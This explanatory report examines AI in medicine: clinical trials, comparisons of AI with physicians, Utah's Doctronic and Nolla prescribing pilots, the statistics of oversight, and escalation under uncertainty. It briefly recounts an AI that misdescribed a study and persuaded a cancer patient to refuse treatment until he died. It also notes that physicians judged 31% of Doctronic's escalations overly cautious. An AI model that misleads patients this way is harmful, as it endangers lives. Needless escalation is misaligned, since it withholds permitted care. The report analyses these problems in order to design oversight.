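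Officers also left much of the advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 of the 1,000 completely, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The physicians judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. At most 195 of those 716 were decisions to follow the advice completely, and at most 82 involved poor or neutral advice, so in at least 439 cases officers disregarded some or all of a good piece of advice without a good reason.

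An earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics had more encouraging results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access to the tool. The study is weaker evidence because it didn't assign clinicians at random, but the clinics also actively encouraged staff to use the tool, which Agweyu and colleagues did not do. Their result shows what happens when a clinic installs the tool and lets staff decide how much to use it. It can't show how the AI would have performed alone, because no group of patients received AI care without an officer.

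### How AI alone compares with doctors

The best-known comparison in an emergency department tested OpenAI's o1 model. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 79 patients admitted to a Boston hospital from its emergency department. At three stages, o1 and two physicians read the same information and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which ones came from AI. The table shows how often each list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close.

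| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At triage, when the least information was available, o1 was right for nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, its lead had narrowed to three patients. The version published in *Science* in April 2026 covers 76 cases. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that version's triage figures as 67.1% for o1 and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

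The two physicians compared with o1 were internal medicine specialists who never met the patients, though headlines presented the result as AI beating emergency doctors. Nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined each patient and written up what they found. By the last stage, the record included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. The study shows that o1 could interpret these notes better than the two physicians could, which is impressive, but it relied on clinicians to write them.

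Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, also pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Emergency doctors often have to decide who can't wait and what to do immediately, before anyone knows the diagnosis. In a separate set of training cases, the related model o1-preview did not list significantly more of the dangerous, must-not-miss diagnoses than physicians did.

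MIRA, an AI agent from Dresden and Heidelberg, interviewed patients, ordered tests and prescribed treatment inside a simulated hospital record system. The cases came from real emergency records, but another language model played the patients. Across 311 cases, MIRA's diagnosis was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield observed that MIRA's lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis. The lead was smallest for pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are among the most common reasons people go to an emergency department. MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians, which could explain some of its accuracy. Another expert quoted there warned that MIRA's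 language model might have learned from published papers about the same set of records. MIRA's developers present it as a co-pilot for clinicians, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026).

*Nature* published the MIRA study alongside one of AMIE, a conversational system from Google. Across 100 simulated cases with several visits each, AMIE's treatment and testing plans were as good as those of 21 primary care physicians, and sometimes better. Xing noted that in an earlier study with real patients, doctors had produced more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE, so success with actors may not carry over to a clinic.

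Companies have since replaced the language models in these studies with stronger ones. Goh's trial used GPT-4, the Kenyan trial GPT-4o, and MIRA a combination of GPT-4o and o1-preview. When the *Nature* papers came out, The Decoder reported that the models behind MIRA and AMIE were already outdated.

Performance can differ greatly from one model to the next. On five patient management cases, Brodeur and colleagues report median scores of 42% for GPT-4 and 86% for o1-preview. Physicians scored 34% with conventional resources and 41% with GPT-4. The published comparisons therefore probably understate how well current AI would do on the same tests. They are less useful for predicting how well clinicians would do with current AI, because a stronger model helps only if clinicians know when to accept its advice.

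### Emanuel's argument for AI alone

In August 2026, Emanuel and three co-authors published an essay in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, asking whether autonomous AI will give better care than doctors who use AI. They think it probably will for five tasks, which Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* lists in their words:

- eliciting medically relevant information
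- establishing a differential diagnosis (a list of the possible causes)
- specifying diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They expect AI to be ready to do such work by itself in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

The first step in their argument is that AI already matches or outperforms physicians at these tasks, and that the gap is likely to widen. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes their evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they could in a hospital.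 In October 2026, Microsoft reported a smaller margin, with its tool more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

The second step in Emanuel and his co-authors' argument is that once AI is consistently better than doctors, adding a doctor makes care worse. They rely on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on the 52 clinical studies, which found that human-AI teams didn't outperform AI alone on average. In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one.

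If the AI in the earlier example improved from 900 right answers to 990, and the doctor still overrode 8% of its right answers and corrected 30% of its wrong ones, the team would get about 914 right. That is 76 fewer than the AI alone, compared with 42 fewer before the improvement. Her involvement could still be worthwhile if the errors she corrected were much more harmful than the ones she introduced. They would need to be 2.4 times as harmful on average with the weaker AI, and about 26 times with the stronger one.

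But the doctor might learn to override a better AI less often, or the hospital might let her do so only when she has information that the AI lacked. The meta-analyses show how teams have performed so far, and most of those teams had little experience working together. The essay's second step is more a warning about badly designed oversight than a proof that oversight can't work.

Two of the essay's authors also have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company whose chief executive is his co-author Neal Khosla. This doesn't refute the argument, but readers should keep it in mind when considering which studies the essay emphasises.

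### The replies, and Emanuel's answer

The most common objection is that the evidence comes from simulations. The cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real medicine. Tod Worner, an internist writing in The Blaze (2026), complained that none of the studies was a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical endpoints. That standard is unreasonable because there is no placebo for a doctor. The essay does cite one randomised trial, of an AI that adjusted insulin doses, but a single trial in diabetes can't support a conclusion about all five tasks.

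Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a better version of the objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He argues that hospitals spent decades learning that better scores on measurable steps don't always make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which diagnoses and plans improved but treatment failures didn't significantly fall. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit to patients, but it does show that nobody can assume one. Few other studies can settle the question. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that most measured short-term performance on a task.

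Emanuel accepts that AI needs testing with real patients. He told Southwick that the obstacle is the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment, and that few hospitals will try without them. He and his co-authors also acknowledge that physicians matched or outperformed AI in a few recent studies, for example in cases with unusual features.

Another objection is that medicine involves more than text. NPR describes a four-month-old boy in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until the AI flagged his raised heart rate and advised her to check his heart. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent him home without the AI's advice, but the AI couldn't have heard the sound itself. Emanuel's proposal covers only cognitive tasks, so it leaves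 room for someone to examine the patient. But those tasks include gathering information, which is hard to separate from examining a sick baby.

Patients also want different things. In NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, a doctor imagines two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Surgery or radiation could cause incontinence and affect their sex lives, and one man might accept that risk while the other preferred to wait. Even an accurate diagnosis can't settle which choice is right for each man. This is a strong argument against letting AI choose by following a guideline, but a weaker one for leaving the choice to a doctor, because the decision belongs to the patient, and an AI could explain the options and ask what matters to him. Researchers would have to test whether patients would speak as frankly to an AI as to a doctor,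 and understand the options as well.

Emanuel's strongest answer is that the present system also harms people. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States every year. In an *Atlantic* essay that Worner quotes, Emanuel wrote that excessive caution "could hold untold numbers of Americans back from better health." Nobody knows whether AI alone would prevent even a tenth of those errors without adding as many new ones, but if it would, each year of delay would leave about 80,000 people dead or disabled who might have avoided it.

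The argument from access is stronger still where doctors are scarce. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The physician Robert Wachter has predicted that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class", while people who can afford it will see doctors who use AI. Someone who would otherwise see nobody might gladly accept AI-only care. But most of the evidence that AI does well comes from complete, well-written records, which are least likely to exist where nobody can examine the patient and write them.

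A trial could settle much of the dispute by comparing a clinician, a clinician with AI, and an AI whose plan a clinician may stop only for specified reasons. It would need to follow real patients long enough to see who recovers. In the meantime, a hospital can run an AI alongside ordinary care and record its diagnoses without showing them to anyone. It can then compare them with the final diagnoses to see how often the AI was right when the doctors were wrong, and the reverse. If the AI proves consistently better at a task, the hospital should restrict overrides to cases where the clinician has examined the patient, learned what the patient wants, or found other information the AI didn't have.

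## Clinical tasks that AI carries out itself

Some AI systems already make clinical decisions without a clinician approving each one. The oldest do a single narrow job. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends retesting in a year. It is only for adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. It doesn't look for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a patient with a clear result still needs ordinary eye examinations.

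ChestLink, which has had European approval since 2022, reports a chest X-ray on its own only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. Every other image goes to a radiologist. In 2023, a Danish team published a test of ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, or about 8% of the total workload. It would also have cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal images, one of them with a critical finding. That miss rate is low, but about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal.

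UpDoc, the insulin-dosing system described earlier, can act only within limits that a clinician sets for each patient. Too much insulin can kill within hours, so a limit on the dose protects the patient better than a later review. In a 32-patient Stanford trial of a similar voice assistant, those who used it reached the right dose after a median of 15 days. At least half of the comparison group hadn't reached theirs when the trial ended after eight weeks.

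### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's prescribing pilots give AI a much broader job. The state lets companies test AI under temporary agreements that set aside some state rules. In the best-known pilot, Doctronic, an AI system, renews prescriptions written by a clinician. It charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal has five steps.

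1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The AI looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
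4. The AI questions the patient.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal for the patient's pharmacy. If the case is complex or raises a safety concern, it goes to a physician.

The questions cover the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, other drugs and supplements, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and current symptoms. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

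About 190 common drugs are eligible, including birth control, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that it also excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That seems inconsistent with the inclusion of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that can damage the kidneys. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug that can cause dependence, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

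The agreement moves Doctronic through three phases.

- In phase one, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy (level 2).
- In phase two, the AI sends the renewals itself, and a physician checks every one afterwards for the next 1,000 patients (level 3).
- In phase three, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month, and otherwise see only the cases that the AI, a patient or a pharmacist sends them (level 4).

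Phase one originally covered the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medications needs 250 filled prescriptions and the state's approval before it can move to the next phase.

In August 2026, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. (Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a check of only 10% of cases, which is much weaker than what the agreement requires.)

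### What the Doctronic figures show

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. At these rates, out of 1,000 cases, physicians would accept about 655 renewals and question 65, and would judge 193 escalations appropriate and 87 overly cautious.

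The state published these figures, but Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and they judged each one on the information that the AI had gathered. If that information left out an abnormal blood test, the reviewer might not have known about it and could have counted a dangerous renewal as correct.

Doctronic's own claims are more favourable. Before the pilot, it told regulators that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care consultations, a different task from the pilot's, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of them. Since the launch, the company has claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events.

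The 97% agreement rate probably depends on a second opinion. Fierce Healthcare reported that when the first physician questioned a renewal, a second one reviewed it, and that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. It did not report any second review of the renewals the first physician had accepted, some of which a second physician might well have questioned. Counting this way can therefore raise the agreement rate above 91% but can't lower it.

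In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, State of Utah officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging if physicians handle renewals well, but the pilot hasn't measured how often physicians make mistakes when renewing prescriptions without AI.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later data that Doctronic had reported to the state, covering January to September 2026, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns and had both reviewing physicians disagreeing with the AI. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, those 13 were more than 2% of them.

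In phase one, a physician can stop a renewal before the patient gets the drug, so a safety concern need not lead to an injury. After about three months, the state reported no serious incidents and said the disagreements it had seen ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures on the state's behalf.

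The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases but completed at most about a quarter of requests, probably because the two figures count different things. Many requests may have ended before the AI recommended anything, because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. If so, the patients whose renewals went through may have had simpler cases than the average patient who wants one.

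The small total also limits how far the pilot could have advanced. If only renewals completed by the AI count towards the 250, at most two groups of drugs could have reached it by the end of September.

### Nolla's acne pilot and August AI

Unlike Doctronic, Nolla Health's app can start a new treatment. It opened to patients in Utah on October 5, 2026. The patient scans their face and fills in a medical history, and the software then scores the acne from clear to severe, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy (HealthDay, 2026).

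Nolla can prescribe only eight drugs, all applied to the skin. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne or a medical reason to avoid the drug. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Assess acne and start treatment |
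| Drugs | About 190, including blood thinners | Eight creams, gels and similar products |
| Physician reviews every case beforehand | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later spot checks | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's shorter review is defensible because the stakes are lower, even though it involves starting a drug rather than continuing one. An unsuitable acne cream will usually cause redness or peeling, and the patient can stop using it. A patient who gets another 90 days of a blood thinner after developing a stomach ulcer could bleed to death.

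August AI is closer to Doctronic. It refills existing prescriptions for stable adults after checking the pharmacy record, looking for drug interactions and gaps in treatment, and screening for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Here too, physicians at first review refills before they are issued, and in later phases they review them afterwards. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* reports that the state applied some lessons from Doctronic by adding outside evaluators, better links to health records, and a formula for deciding which drugs are too risky to include.

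### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The AI might never make one, or it might make them so rarely that none has come up yet. If it makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

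(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.2%

The upper bound on the serious error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. The true rate may be far lower, but the record isn't enough to establish that. At a rate of 1.2%, the next 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes about 3/(*n·d*). The last column of the table gives the bound when they catch half.

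| Reviewed cases with no serious error found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% |

A clean record is also evidence only about the kinds of cases it contains. Under Utah's original rule, Doctronic could have left phase one after 250 patients even if only ten of them took a blood thinner. Ten clean cases are very little evidence, since they leave an upper bound of 26% on the error rate. The change to counting each medication group separately was an improvement, but it doesn't completely solve the problem, because the drug list puts low-dose aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner. If the review groups follow those classes, 250 prescriptions mostly for aspirin could allow the AI to renew apixaban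 by itself.

Spot checks are an even weaker safeguard. If the AI makes a serious error in 0.5% of cases and physicians check a random 10%, only one case in 2,000 is both wrong and checked. On average, ten errors occur by the time a physician looks at one, and the other nine have already reached patients. There is about a 35% chance that the first ten errors all go unchecked. If physicians check only 5% of cases, the average rises to twenty errors, or forty if they also miss half of the errors they review. With monthly checks, a patient may have finished a 30-day supply before anyone sees the mistake.

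The problem is worse in a small pilot. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 67 renewals a month on average, so a 10% sample would be six or seven a month. At an error rate of 0.5%, physicians would need about 30 months to find their first error, and the pilot can last three years at most. It would make more sense to check every renewal for blood thinners and very few for allergy pills than to check the same share for every drug.

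### What can go wrong with automatic renewals

The AI may not have access to the laboratory results and notes that a doctor would use. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it doesn't show that a patient's kidneys have failed or that a hospital told them to stop a drug last week. Doctronic asks patients about tests, but they don't always know their results. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found no evidence in the public materials that the system could access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and they pointed out that its rules can't escalate a case based on data it doesn't have.

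Patients can also learn which answers get them the drug. Someone who reported unusual bruising and was sent to a physician may deny it next time. Excluding controlled substances removes the most obvious reason to lie, but people who are busy or can't afford a visit may also lie to avoid one. An outside test found potential weaknesses in Doctronic when users deliberately tried to manipulate it. The state says its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, but that doesn't fully cover an ordinary patient who gives one false answer to get the drug.

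Even honest patients' circumstances change between renewals. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that after six months he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, leaving the doctor to work out whether the drug caused it. A chatbot can ask about headaches, perhaps more reliably than a rushed doctor, but it won't detect that the patient is short of breath after walking from the car park. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns that fewer visits mean fewer chances for preventive care, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

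The AI can also repeat one fault across many patients, and it may have such a fault even if its record shows no errors. If its list of drug interactions lacks a dangerous pair, the omission won't show up in 250 cases unless at least one of those patients takes both drugs.

Another concern is scope creep, the gradual extension of a system to tasks that nobody originally agreed to. Mello considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk, but she has seen approval of one use of AI quickly lead to a much larger role for it (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). Doctronic's founders hope to add injections such as the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes and weight loss. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), co-founder Adam Oskowitz imagines the AI ordering tests and analysing the results. Within a year, Utah went from letting AI renew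 prescriptions to letting it start new ones, and the state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 new proposals.

None of this is wrong in itself, provided each new task requires its own approval. Scope creep is less visible when it happens within an existing task. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. Patients would notice no difference, but the AI would then be deciding harder cases than those in its track record. The state said it was in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

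### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, they said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

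The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued the next day, said that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that outside medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This answers the concern about phase one, provided the reviewers read each renewal before approving it. But the board mainly objected to renewals without a clinician's judgement, which begin in phase two.

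The state made a better argument in May, when it considered whether to require access to each patient's health record. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out many of the patients the AI could help most and hold the AI to a higher standard than the people it replaces. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memorandum also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. Existing ways of getting a refill are often no more careful than using the AI without the record. Doctors covering for a colleague approve queued requests with little review, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, from the pharmacy's records alone.

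This is a fair point about ordinary renewals, which often fall short of the standard the board's letter describes. It is less convincing about emergency refills, because those get a patient through a gap, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy itself acknowledged that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic treats. People without a doctor may gain the most from quick renewals, but they are also the least likely to have anyone following their blood tests.

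The figure of 125,000 deaths also overstates what a renewal service could prevent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription filled, including cases where people can't afford the drug. After three months, the state had no robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients take their medication.

The state's AI office eventually recommended a compromise. Doctronic would ask patients to share their health records or accept a free video appointment, and would record the reason if they declined. The office proposed much stricter rules for some drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which increase bleeding, the AI would ask about bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned operations, and would send the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would also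 need current laboratory results on file and a physician's visit after about 90 days. These rules address the board's objection for the drugs where it is strongest, while keeping renewals of allergy pills quick and cheap.

### When to reduce or restore review

The proposal attached to Doctronic's agreement lists measures the company must report in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. For the acne pilot, the state requires at least 95% agreement and no case in which the AI ignored a rule that should have stopped it. But the result of an agreement test can depend on whose judgement counts. Doctronic would fail a 95% test on the first reviewer's judgement (91%) and pass if either reviewer's approval were enough (97%). The agreement should specify whose judgement counts before anyone knows the result.

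Agreement is also the wrong measure on its own, because a reviewer who approves everything always agrees with the AI. Before a group of drugs leaves phase one, the state should set a maximum rate of serious errors for it, based on the stakes, and require enough cases without a serious error to rule out a higher rate. It should also plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. At least some reviewers should work for someone other than the company and have the patient's full record, so that they can find errors the AI made because it lacked information.

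Restoring human review should be quicker than removing it. If a severe injury occurs in the acne pilot, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians resume reviewing every prescription. Other events should prompt a similar response.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A renewal seriously harms a patient, or nearly does | Review every case beforehand until someone finds the cause, and trace all patients the same fault could affect |
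| The company updates the model or makes it less cautious | Restart the count for every group of drugs that the change affects |
| The company adds a drug | Start that drug in phase one, whatever the record of the others |
| Spot checks find more errors than the limit allows | Return that group to review beforehand |
| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | Stop counting their approvals as evidence of safety |

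For a blood thinner, a reasonable limit might be one serious error in 1,000 renewals. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 3,000 renewals without a serious error, even if reviewers catch every mistake. At the pace of its first nine months, Doctronic would need nearly four years to reach that number, even if every renewal were for a blood thinner. A physician should therefore keep approving blood thinner renewals before they are issued for as long as the pilot lasts.

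## What the AI system should do when it is unsure

Physicians can check every blood thinner renewal, but no health service has enough physicians to check everything an AI does. Once a task moves to level 3 or 4, a patient's safety depends partly on whether the system stops when it has too little information or its confidence is too low to continue. At levels 1 and 2, clinicians can check the system's output faster if it flags the weak parts.

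### What each level requires

A system at any level should also do everything in the rows above its own.

| Level | What the system should do when it is unsure |
|---|---|
| 1: advises | Show its evidence, name the missing facts, state how uncertain it is, and keep its answer unless the user gives a reason to change it |
| 2: prepares an action for approval | Mark the doubtful parts of the draft and leave a space blank instead of guessing |
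| 3: acts, with later review | Act only within its assigned task and where review can still undo the harm, and put doubtful cases first in the review queue |
| 4: acts, and calls a person under set rules | Stop before an irreversible step if a required fact is missing or its confidence is too low, and tell the person taking over why |

Suppose the family doctor's tool finds warfarin in a patient's chart, but no prescription for it since the spring. At level 1, it should show her the date of the last prescription and prompt her to check whether he still takes the drug. At level 2, if the chart has no recent kidney test, it should leave the antibiotic dose blank, because a hurried doctor may sign a plausible dose but will probably notice an empty box. At level 4, it shouldn't send the prescription without a recent kidney test result and confirmation of whether he still takes warfarin.

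When an AI system shows its evidence, a reference can be real and still not support the claim. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. An AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse, citing a study that it had described wrongly. Two of the study's authors contradicted the AI, but Riley kept refusing treatment until it was too late, and he died of his cancer. Few patients can ask a study's authors what they meant, but a link to the exact sentence in a study or line in a chart at least lets the reader check the claim in seconds.

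A general-purpose model can produce an answer to almost any question, so the software around it has to keep it within its assigned task. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model only reads a one-line description of an emergency patient and picks the best match from 224 topics in the American College of Radiology's guidelines. Ordinary software then looks up which scan the guidelines recommend for that topic. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the scan directly, it often ordered unnecessary ones and sometimes ordered none when the patient needed one. With the lookup, the model can still pick the wrong topic, but it can't order a scan that the guidelines don't contain.

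### Missing information

Doctronic's critics pointed out that a system can't escalate a case based on data it doesn't have. A confidence score doesn't solve this problem, because the model calculates the score only from the data it has.

A better safeguard is a written list, for each task, of the facts that must be present and recent. Ordinary software can then block the action whenever one is missing or out of date, however confident the model is. The list should be short and include only facts that could change what the system does, because a patient faced with thirty questions may give up or click through them. To choose an antibiotic dose, for example, the system may need to know the patient's kidney function but usually not their occupation.

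Recent tests of medical language models provide little evidence of whether the models ask for information they need. Yao and colleagues left out 49 cases because the description contained too little information. This made scoring easier, but in those cases the right response would have been to ask for more. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), models talked to a simulated patient for three rounds before giving a diagnosis. They were about as accurate as on written cases (within six percentage points), but the patient began with a detailed account of the history, symptoms and test findings, which left little to ask.

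The tests are even less informative about declining to answer. Zuo and colleagues made each model finish by choosing one of four options, and Manoranjan and colleagues required a ranked list of five diagnoses after every message, so a model could not get credit for requesting an X-ray first. The figures from Doctronic's pilot are more useful because the system could hand a case over. Physicians judged 31% of its escalations overly cautious.

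### Stating uncertainty

A language model may write "the most likely diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung" in the same confident tone whether the chance is 95% or 40%. A reader who relies on the tone will treat both answers alike. Words such as "probably" help a little, but different readers take them to mean different probabilities.

A stated probability is more useful, provided it is calibrated. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often the system is right, so about nine in ten of the answers it gives 90% are correct. A hospital can check this by collecting 200 answers that the system gave 90% and counting the correct ones. If only 140 are correct, "90%" means 70% in that hospital. The system should also state what would resolve the uncertainty, such as a CT scan of the lung arteries, because a clinician can act on that more easily than on a number.

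Manoranjan and colleagues asked nine models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5, so the ratings give a reader little help in telling stronger diagnoses from weaker ones. They did carry some information, since every model abandoned diagnoses it had rated 5 less often than those it had rated lower. But when the simulated patient expressed mild doubt without giving a medical reason, MedGemma-27B, a model with extra medical training, still abandoned 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated 5, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 93.5%. The study can't show whether the models were calibrated, because a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

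### Choosing the escalation threshold

Suppose a level 4 system handles 1,000 cases and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. It estimates a 99% chance that its answer is right in 600 cases, 95% in 200, 90% in 100, 70% in 60 and 50% in 40. It is therefore wrong in 64 cases. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the system escalates every case where its estimated chance of being right is at or below that threshold. An escalation is needless if the system would have been right.

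| Escalate cases with a stated confidence of | Cases escalated | Errors the system acts on | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| 50% or less | 40 | 44 | 20 |
| 70% or less | 100 | 26 | 62 |
| 90% or less | 200 | 16 | 152 |
| 95% or less | 400 | 6 | 342 |

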